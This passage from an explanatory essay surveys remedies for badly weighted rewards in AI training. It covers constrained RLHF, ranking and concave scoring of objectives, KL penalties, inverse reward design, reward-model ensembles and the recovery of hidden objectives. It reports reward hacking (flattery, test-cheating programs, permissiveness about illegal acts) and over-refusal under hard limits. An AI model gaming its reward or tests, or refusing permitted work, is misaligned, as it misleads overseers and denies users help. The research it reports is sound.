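The company still has to choose λ, but any value above 1.5 gives the same result. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the shortfall as small as the developer likes. With helpfulness between 0 and 10, breaking the limit can gain at most 10 points, so with λ = 100 the best policy can fall short by at most 0.1. They used a moderate λ in their experiments, so this guarantee may not cover the models they trained. Their limit also applies to average harm, so if the company can randomise, the best policy is again 60% A and 40% B.

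Human evaluators preferred the new method's answers in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This figure doesn't measure how much the fixed penalty helped, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the model that scores harm. Safe RLHF trains its harm-scoring model partly on comparisons between answers, so a harmless answer can score badly because the alternative was even safer. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs on "safe" or "unsafe" labels and report about 92% agreement with human judgements.

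In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's model gave this answer a harm score of 0.80, and the new model gave it 0.05. A bad measure of harm can push a chatbot towards B even if everyone agrees on the limit on harm.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains a language model with a safety threshold and a multiplier, but puts a ceiling on the multiplier. The ceiling has to be high enough to enforce the limit. With a ceiling of 0.9, A would remain the best of the three chatbots in every round, despite breaking the limit each time. The model tested had only 70 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works for modern chatbots.

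### Ranking the objectives

If the company ranks the chatbots in lexicographic order with safety first, B wins with a safety score of 10. B is useless, but its helpfulness score of 0 does not affect the ranking.

A threshold fixes this. If the company counts safety only up to 4, A scores 0 and both B and C score 4, so C wins because it is more helpful. A similar method, which Shakerinava and colleagues credit to Wray and others (2015), allows some slack on each objective. With a slack of 6 points on safety, C is close enough to B to remain eligible, and then wins on helpfulness.

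Strict ranking works well when one objective really comes first. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of reaching a goal first and reaching it quickly second. In the corridor with a goal at one end and a pit at the other, an agent with this ranking heads for the goal however large the penalty per step. The sudden switch at a step reward of −2/9 disappears, because saving time can no longer outweigh reaching the goal instead of the pit.

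Shakerinava and colleagues also proved in 2025 that strictly ranking objectives keeps a convenient property of ordinary scalar rewards. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and the agent discounts later rewards on every objective, some fixed, non-random policy is best from every starting point. Constrained problems do not always have such a policy.

Suppose the hospital allows its robot an average of 0.3 bumps per trip. The lobby is faster but causes 0.5 bumps on average, while the service corridor causes 0.1. If the trip starts at the junction of the two routes, the robot should take the lobby half the time, which averages exactly 0.3. If the trip starts in a crowded entrance hall that causes 0.2 bumps on the way to the junction, the robot should always take the corridor. The best choice at the junction therefore depends on where the robot came from. If the hospital instead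 ranks bumps first and time second, the robot should take the corridor in both cases.

Limits cause this difficulty because they violate two of the axioms behind scalar utility, independence and continuity, whereas strict ranking violates only continuity. The theorem covers strict ranking, which selects B from the three chatbots, but not the more useful ranking with a threshold, which selects C.

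Thresholds also make learning harder. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider building a threshold into a single reward. Like Chebyshev scalarisation, a threshold applies to the whole run, so the agent gets no feedback until the end and has to track its score on each objective. They argue that if the agent has to do that anyway, it might as well learn from the separate scores.

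### Giving the worst-served objective more weight

Limits and thresholds treat a safety score of 3.9 very differently from one of 4. A smoother approach is to transform each score with a concave function, which rises more and more slowly, and then add up the results. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several such functions. The most successful was

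f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

With each score transformed to ln(1 + score), raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the total, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. A and B each score 10 on one objective and 0 on the other, so each totals ln 11 + ln 1 = 2.40. C scores 4 on both and has the highest total, ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.22.

Losses count for much more than gains. A score of −3 on one objective contributes about −19, and offsetting that would take a score of about 194 million on another. A loss like this is close to a veto, although a large enough gain elsewhere can still make up for any loss.

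Earlier work had used −e⁻ˣ for both gains and losses. That function gives almost no credit for improving a score that is already good, since going from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007. In a foraging game with food, drink and gold, an agent using the new function collected more gold than one using the old function, with very little loss in the other resources.

Smith and colleagues also compared the function with a thresholded ranking and a plain weighted sum in four small grid games. In each game, the agent had one score for its task and another for avoiding unwanted side effects:

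- In Breakable Bottles, it delivers two bottles and may drop and break one if it carries both at once. Unbreakable Bottles is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Doors, it can take a shortcut through doors that it should close behind it.
- In Sokoban, it has to move a box out of its way, either into a corner where it gets stuck or, with more steps, to a place where the move can be undone.

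They judged the agents by a third score, never given to the agents, that heavily penalised lasting side effects. The table shows the average over 5,000 rounds of learning, repeated 100 times.

| Game | Concave function | Thresholded ranking | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

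The concave function beat the thresholded ranking in three of the four games, though only slightly in two of them, and lost badly in Sokoban. In the three games it won, it learned faster, but the two methods did equally well by the end of training.

The Sokoban result depends on units. Smith and colleagues repeated the test after multiplying the side-effect score by different factors:

| Side-effect score multiplied by | Concave function | Thresholded ranking | Weighted sum |
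|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −14.98 | −14.95 | −14.99 |
| 1 | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |
| 10 | 10.92 | 10.72 | −14.95 |
| 100 | 3.76 | 10.49 | 10.86 |

The scores near −15 probably come from agents that learned to push the box into the corner, where two penalties of 25 cancel the 50 points for reaching the goal. All three methods can avoid this, but only if the side-effect score is large enough. The weighted sum needed a much larger score than the concave function or the threshold, so those two reduced the problem of choosing units but did not remove it.

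The chatbot example shows the same weakness. If the company scores the chatbots from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10, A and B get ln 2 = 0.69 each, while C gets 2 × ln 1.4 = 0.67 and loses. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because a change of units multiplies every chatbot's product by the same factor. Vamplew and colleagues describe a version of this rule that researchers use to share benefits fairly between people. Multiplication would select C on either scale, but it fails if scores can be negative, because two negative scores have a positive product.

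### Whether the choice has only moved

Each of these methods replaces the weight with another decision that somebody must make, and the table shows how much the result can depend on that decision. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, object that adding objectives does not solve the problem, because when objectives conflict the agent "must still decide which one to follow".

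| Method | Decision | Result | Different decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, no randomising | Safety at least 4 | C | At least 4.1 | B |
| Limit on the average | Safety at least 4 | 60% A, 40% B | At least 4.1 | 59% A, 41% B |
| Strict ranking | Safety first | B | Helpfulness first | A |
| Ranking with a threshold | Safety counts up to 4 | C | Up to 4.1 | B |
| Concave function | Scores from 0 to 10 | C | Scores from 0 to 1 | A or B |

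Raising a limit by 0.1 can replace a cautious chatbot with one that refuses everything, so behaviour can be as sensitive to a limit as to a weight. Only the limit on the average changes behaviour smoothly, and it does so by giving most users the dangerous chatbot.

Brennan and colleagues would rather have agents learn the trade-off from experience. In their model, people sometimes reward an agent for completing a task and sometimes for following a rule of conduct. An agent with fixed weights will almost always choose the task once it is valuable enough, even when people never reward that choice. An agent that learns from the rewards comes to make the same trade-offs as the people who give them. But Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment would teach bad trade-offs just as effectively, and that later training on tasks alone can undo what the agent has learned.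 A built-in prohibition would survive such training, but experience could not correct it if it were mistaken.

The objection is right that no method removes the need to choose, but these methods can improve the choice. Some of them can select C, which no weighted sum can do. People may also find the new decision easier to make and to dispute. A customer or regulator who has never heard of a multiplier can still ask why the company accepts a safety score of 4. Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers who write a scalar reward are making decisions that belong to others, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. If the engineers present a set of policies instead, the government can choose for itself.

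Separate scores also let people explain a decision afterwards, as in the example of the household robot and the vase. The multiplier can also show how the objectives trade off. In the chatbot example, it stays around 1, which means that requiring one more point of safety lowers helpfulness by about one point. Raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 does lower average helpfulness from 6 to 5.9. The company never chose this exchange rate, but it can now publish the rate and consider whether the limit is worth the lost helpfulness.

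This reply has limits. A published average of (6, 4) would not show that most conversations score 0 for safety. Each score may also be a sum that hides trade-offs, for example if "safety" combines violent content with breaches of privacy. People also have to look at the scores and have the power to change the decision, which no training method can guarantee.

### Costs and the number of objectives

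Learning with several objectives generally takes more computing power than learning with one, and Vamplew and colleagues say the gap grows with the number of objectives. They also say that learning many policies at once can save effort later if priorities change. Multi-objective methods are also less developed, because less than 1% of reinforcement learning research is about them.

Trying every combination of weights quickly becomes impractical as objectives are added. With weights spaced 0.1 apart, two objectives need 11 training runs, three need 66, four need 286 and ten need 92,378. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues note that most research covers two to four objectives, and that most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers. A system based on one well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten objectives. Some methods scale better. One language-model method balances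 19 objectives, and averaging the parameters of specialised copies of a model needs only one training run per objective.

The list of options also gets longer. Suppose we pick two policies at random and their scores on different objectives are unrelated. With two objectives, there is a 50% chance that one policy beats the other on both, so we can discard the worse one. With ten objectives, the chance that one beats the other on all ten is about 0.2%. Almost every policy is then Pareto-optimal, and someone has to choose from a long list by comparing ten scores for each policy.

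Limits need less computation, because one training run can handle several of them, each with its own multiplier. But every limit needs its own measure, and for language models that usually means more human judgements. In *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, Paunova (2025) says that collecting separate judgements for each objective costs two to three times as much as collecting overall judgements, and warns that hard limits can make models refuse too much. Paunova also reports that a method with separate scores for aspects such as meaning, structure and format reached 73.8% on a test of following instructions, against 41.2% for ordinary training. The method is Paunova's own, so other researchers would need to repeat the comparison.

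An agent becomes more likely to refuse too much as objectives are added. Suppose every action has an independent 10% chance of doing some harm on each objective. With two objectives, 81% of actions do no harm, but with 30 objectives only 4% do none. An agent that judges each action by its worst score will then usually prefer to do nothing. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas call this decision paralysis in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the concave rule blocks an action it would have chosen under a weighted sum and no other usable plan remains.

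## Remedies that keep one number but rely on it less

Separate scores require more human judgements and computing power, so many developers keep a single reward. They can limit the damage from a badly chosen reward by restricting how far they optimize for it or by examining it before using it.

### Penalising departures from a reference model

When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a reward with a reversed sign, a penalty for drifting from ordinary language kept the text readable. Developers call this a KL penalty, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. With it, training maximises

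average reward − λ × KL

where KL is the average of log(π/ρ) over the new model's answers, and π and ρ are again an answer's probabilities under the new model and the reference model. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time the model gives it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

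Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

ρ × e^(reward/λ)

If two answers have the same reward, the second factor is the same for both, so the ratio of their frequencies stays the same as in the reference model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, derives this ratio for any two outputs, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) finds the same for whole groups of outputs with equal rewards.

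In the earlier example based on Geodesic's toy model, a robot at first used the lobby twice as often as the corridor. After training without a penalty, it used the lobby on 92.5% of trips and the corridor on 6.5%. With a KL penalty and λ = 0.2, the best policy uses the lobby on 66% of trips and the corridor on 33%, which keeps the original two-to-one ratio.

The penalty therefore weakens premise 4, that a slight change in the reward can abruptly change the best policy. Adding 0.01 to the reward for the corridor now raises the ratio of corridor to lobby choices by only 5%. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to its earlier policy, whereas entropy regularisation pushes it towards choosing all options equally often.

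Those habits may be bad. The penalty preserves the robot's tendency to use the lobby, which causes five times as many bumps as the corridor. To make the two routes equally common, the designer would have to add a 0.14-point bonus for using the corridor. If the robot had started out using the lobby 100 times as often as the corridor, the bonus would have to be 0.92 points, nearly the reward for a whole delivery.

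The penalty also doesn't correct the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a flattering answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model overrates flattery by 1 point but scores everything else equally.

| Penalty strength λ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the harm from such errors depends on e^(error/λ), so halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 matters much more than halving it from 1 to 0.5. Premise 2 still holds because the exchange rates within the reward are unchanged, and the developer has added another between reward and familiar behaviour.

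A strong KL penalty can also hold back improvement. In *ODIN* (2024), a larger penalty stopped answers from growing too long, but the model stayed closer to its starting point and won fewer comparisons. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes steering training towards policies where small changes to the model hardly affect its reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the KL penalty clearly helped with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with one trained to score answers pessimistically. A developer therefore needs the penalty more when the reward model overrates answers more often.

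Sometimes the reference is only an imitation of the person a developer trusts. An imitator can't rule out much in situations it has never seen, so the penalty for departing from it may be weak where the developer needs it most. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends a more cautious imitator, so that the agent avoids anything the person might never do, not just what the person would never do. This rule may leave the agent with no allowed action, so that it has to ask for help.

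*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose an automatic test gives the same passing score to two kinds of program, one that works and one that cheats. The training record would look identical if the two kinds swapped places, so any correction based only on that record would reduce cheating in one case and reduce working programs in the other. A KL penalty uses only the model and the score, so it can't guarantee less cheating without losing correct answers. Moya and colleagues instead have someone audit some of the accepted answers. In their experiment on a language model, the score had been rising while correctness fell, and corrections based on the audits reversed this.

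### Treating the written reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as an initial belief about which answers are good, and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to the reward itself, and suggests that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of the one the designer intended.

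In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, so she never thinks about lava. If her reward happens to give lava a weight of zero, a robot that follows the reward literally will drive straight through the lava.

The robot can reason about what Alice meant by assuming that she chose a reward that worked well where she tested it:

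probability of the written reward ∝ e^(β × intended return in the test setting)

The intended return is the return that the resulting behaviour earns under the reward Alice had in mind, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that lava is harmless and that it carries a 10-point penalty. Both give the same return on maps without lava, so the written reward doesn't favour either one, and the robot should stay unsure.

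The robot then picks the route with the highest worst-case score. If the route through lava scores 8 points when lava is harmless and −2 when it isn't, and a detour scores 5 either way, the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. Lava covered 5% of the test maps but never appeared in training. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

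The method addresses one part of premise 2, that a reward gives zero weight to anything its designer forgot. It does not help when the designer tested the wrong trade-off and accepted it. If the hospital sets the bump penalty at 9, sees its robot use the lobby, and accepts the result, the method counts this as evidence that the hospital doesn't mind the bumps.

Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected progress to come from asking the designer questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as evidence about a single intention. These are early results with simple rewards, and the original method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which would take a lot of computation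 for a large language model.

### Averaging several reward models

Reward models trained on the same human choices can make different mistakes, so averaging the scores from a group of them, called an ensemble, can offset one model's error. Suppose one of five models gives an off-topic answer a score of 2 and the other four give it −1. The average is −0.4, so the off-topic answer loses to a decent one that gets 0.5 from all five, although it would have won under the first model alone.

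Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more once a language model had trained on one of them. In one test, a reward model or an ensemble of them picked the best of several summaries, and a larger model compared that summary with one from the original language model. The larger model preferred the picked summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five whose members had been pretrained separately.

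Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models failed when all the models made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in the human data used a list format, but a chatbot trained on the ensemble's score used it in roughly 50% of its answers. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved why this happens. As reward models are added, the result approaches what training on the average score across all such models would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. If each model has an independent error of about 1 point, the average of 25 has an error of about 0.2. But if every model scores lists half a point too high, the average does too, and adding models doesn't fix it. The paper does not test ensembles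 in practice.

An ensemble of reward models makes behaviour depend less on which model the developer happened to train, which removes one source of the small changes described in premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 still hold. If every member learned from the same pooled choices about helpfulness and harm, each combines the two into one score, and averaging those scores doesn't separate them.

### Working out the exchange rate before training

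Knox and colleagues drew eight checks from their study of driving rewards, most of which need only the reward formula and a few imagined trips. They address premise 3, that nobody can work out the exchange rates from the total.

One of the rewards they examined, published by Isele and others in 2018, was for crossing a junction. The car loses 10 points for a crash and 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, and earns 1 point for getting across. The exchange rate between a crash and lost time is therefore

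10 / 0.01 = 1,000 steps = 200 seconds

Waiting one more second lowers the score by 0.05 points, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a crash by at least about half a percentage point. If waiting a second would remove only a 0.3% risk of a crash, the car should go at once.

Knox and colleagues also estimated that a whole trip under this reward totals 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying still until time runs out. Driving therefore earns more reward on average than staying still whenever the chance of success is above 83.5%. For a 20-metre crossing, that threshold corresponds to a crash about every 110 metres.

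Another reward on their list gives 600 points for each second of driving at 60 kilometres an hour and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle. The penalty equals the points earned in a sixth of a second at that speed, although a car that crashes also loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip.

A designer can also compare two imagined trips when most people would agree on which is better. If the reward is the share of the route a car completes, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car.

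One way to make the rates at which a reward trades one outcome for another easier to judge is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Stating the figure lets people see it and dispute it. People can also check many of the trade-offs in a reward model, which has no readable formula, by using it to score pairs of examples.

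Premise 4 still holds even with these checks. A designer who knows that a bump counts as much as nine minutes still has to compare the routes to learn that the robot's best route changes at 10.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Designers who edit a reward may want to know whether the edit matters. Adam Gleave and others introduced a distance called EPIC in 2020 that ignores harmless edits, such as multiplying every reward by 60. It first removes any potential-based shaping, and then computes

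distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by harmless edits and 1 for exact opposites. A simplified version for the hospital robot's single choice of route compares each reward with the one that has a bump penalty of 9.9:

| Reward | Lobby | Corridor | Loading yard | Distance | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 9.9 | −12.95 | −12.99 | −17.95 | 0 | Lobby |
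| The same, times 60 | −777 | −779.4 | −1,077 | 0 | Lobby |
| Penalty of 10.1 | −13.05 | −13.01 | −18.05 | 0.007 | Corridor |
| Penalty of 2 | −9 | −12.2 | −14 | 0.33 | Lobby |

The distance correctly ignores the change of scale. But an edit with a distance of 0.007 changes the route, while one with a distance of 0.33 does not. A small distance is a sign that the best policy for one reward also scores well on the other, and here the lobby is only 0.04 points worse than the corridor when the penalty is 10.1. The two policies can still behave differently, so this doesn't affect premise 4.

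In 2023, Joar Skalse and others proposed STARC, a family of distances between reward functions. They proved that a STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on how much score an agent could lose, in the worst case, by training on one reward when the other is correct. A designer would need the correct reward to use this as a safety check, and would train on that reward if they had it. The distances are more useful for comparing two draft rewards, or for testing a reward-learning method on a task where researchers already know the correct reward.

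### Training a fresh agent on the same reward

Designers often learn a reward from human choices while an agent trains on it. The agent may end up behaving well even if the reward is poor, because the reward only had to be right about the behaviour the agent tried during training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues checked for this by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch.

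McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and generated the choices between clips from a known true reward. When the first agent trained for longer between rounds of feedback, it ran better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward model ran worse. The researchers think this happened because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips to compare, so the reward model learns little about how bad running turns into good running, which is what a new agent needs.

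In a second test, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms on a small grid. With a single reward model, many new agents did much worse than the original agent, and some scored almost nothing, because the reward model had given high scores to squares the original agent rarely visited. With an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original, but this was only one very simple task.

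*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, using faulty rewards that its method had repaired. New agents performed almost as well as possible in all three. But in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. A reward can therefore pass the test with one amount of training and fail with another, much as a reward tuned by trial and error can suit only one algorithm.

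Retraining relies on premise 5, that training moves a system towards the policy its reward favours, to show what that policy looks like. Someone still has to recognise bad behaviour. The test also can't reveal exchange rates that don't affect behaviour in the new agent's training environments.

### Reading the objectives inside a reward model

A reward model has millions or billions of parameters, so its exchange rates are much harder to find than those in a driving formula. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to recover them as a short weighted list in plain language. Their method, Obj-Disco, starts from versions of a language model saved at intervals while it trained on the reward:

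1. Find prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. Show another language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Keep the description that most improves the prediction, provided that other models can score answers by it consistently and that the trend is steady.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

One list of objectives for a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness includes specific and clear advice, with a weight of 0.35, longer answers, with 0.27, and being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts, with 0.08. Each objective is scored from 0 to 1, so a full point of permissiveness makes up for a loss of about 0.3 points of length.

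To test such lists, Chen and colleagues trained new models on them and scored the results with the original reward. The new models consistently reached over 90% of the score of models trained on the original reward. In another test, people saw an answer from the original model and chose the most similar one from several alternatives. They chose the answer from Obj-Disco's model 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method.

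This is the most direct answer to premise 3 for language models, but it is not yet reliable. The method listed an undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 attempts on the helpfulness reward, so a developer who ran it once would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem. A simpler method, which asked a language model for all the objectives at once, never listed an undesirable one. A fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance identified one in 44.1% of attempts, which suggests that a careful guess at what might go wrong works nearly as well.

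The method takes a lot of computing power, and the language models that judge the answers have biases. It also needs a model already trained on the reward, so a developer can use it before releasing that model but not before training it. Matching 90% of the reward is a weak guarantee, because a rare but dangerous objective may contribute very little to the total. Even if the list is accurate, premise 2 still holds. The developer can see that permissiveness has a weight of 0.08, but has to decide what the weight should be and train again.
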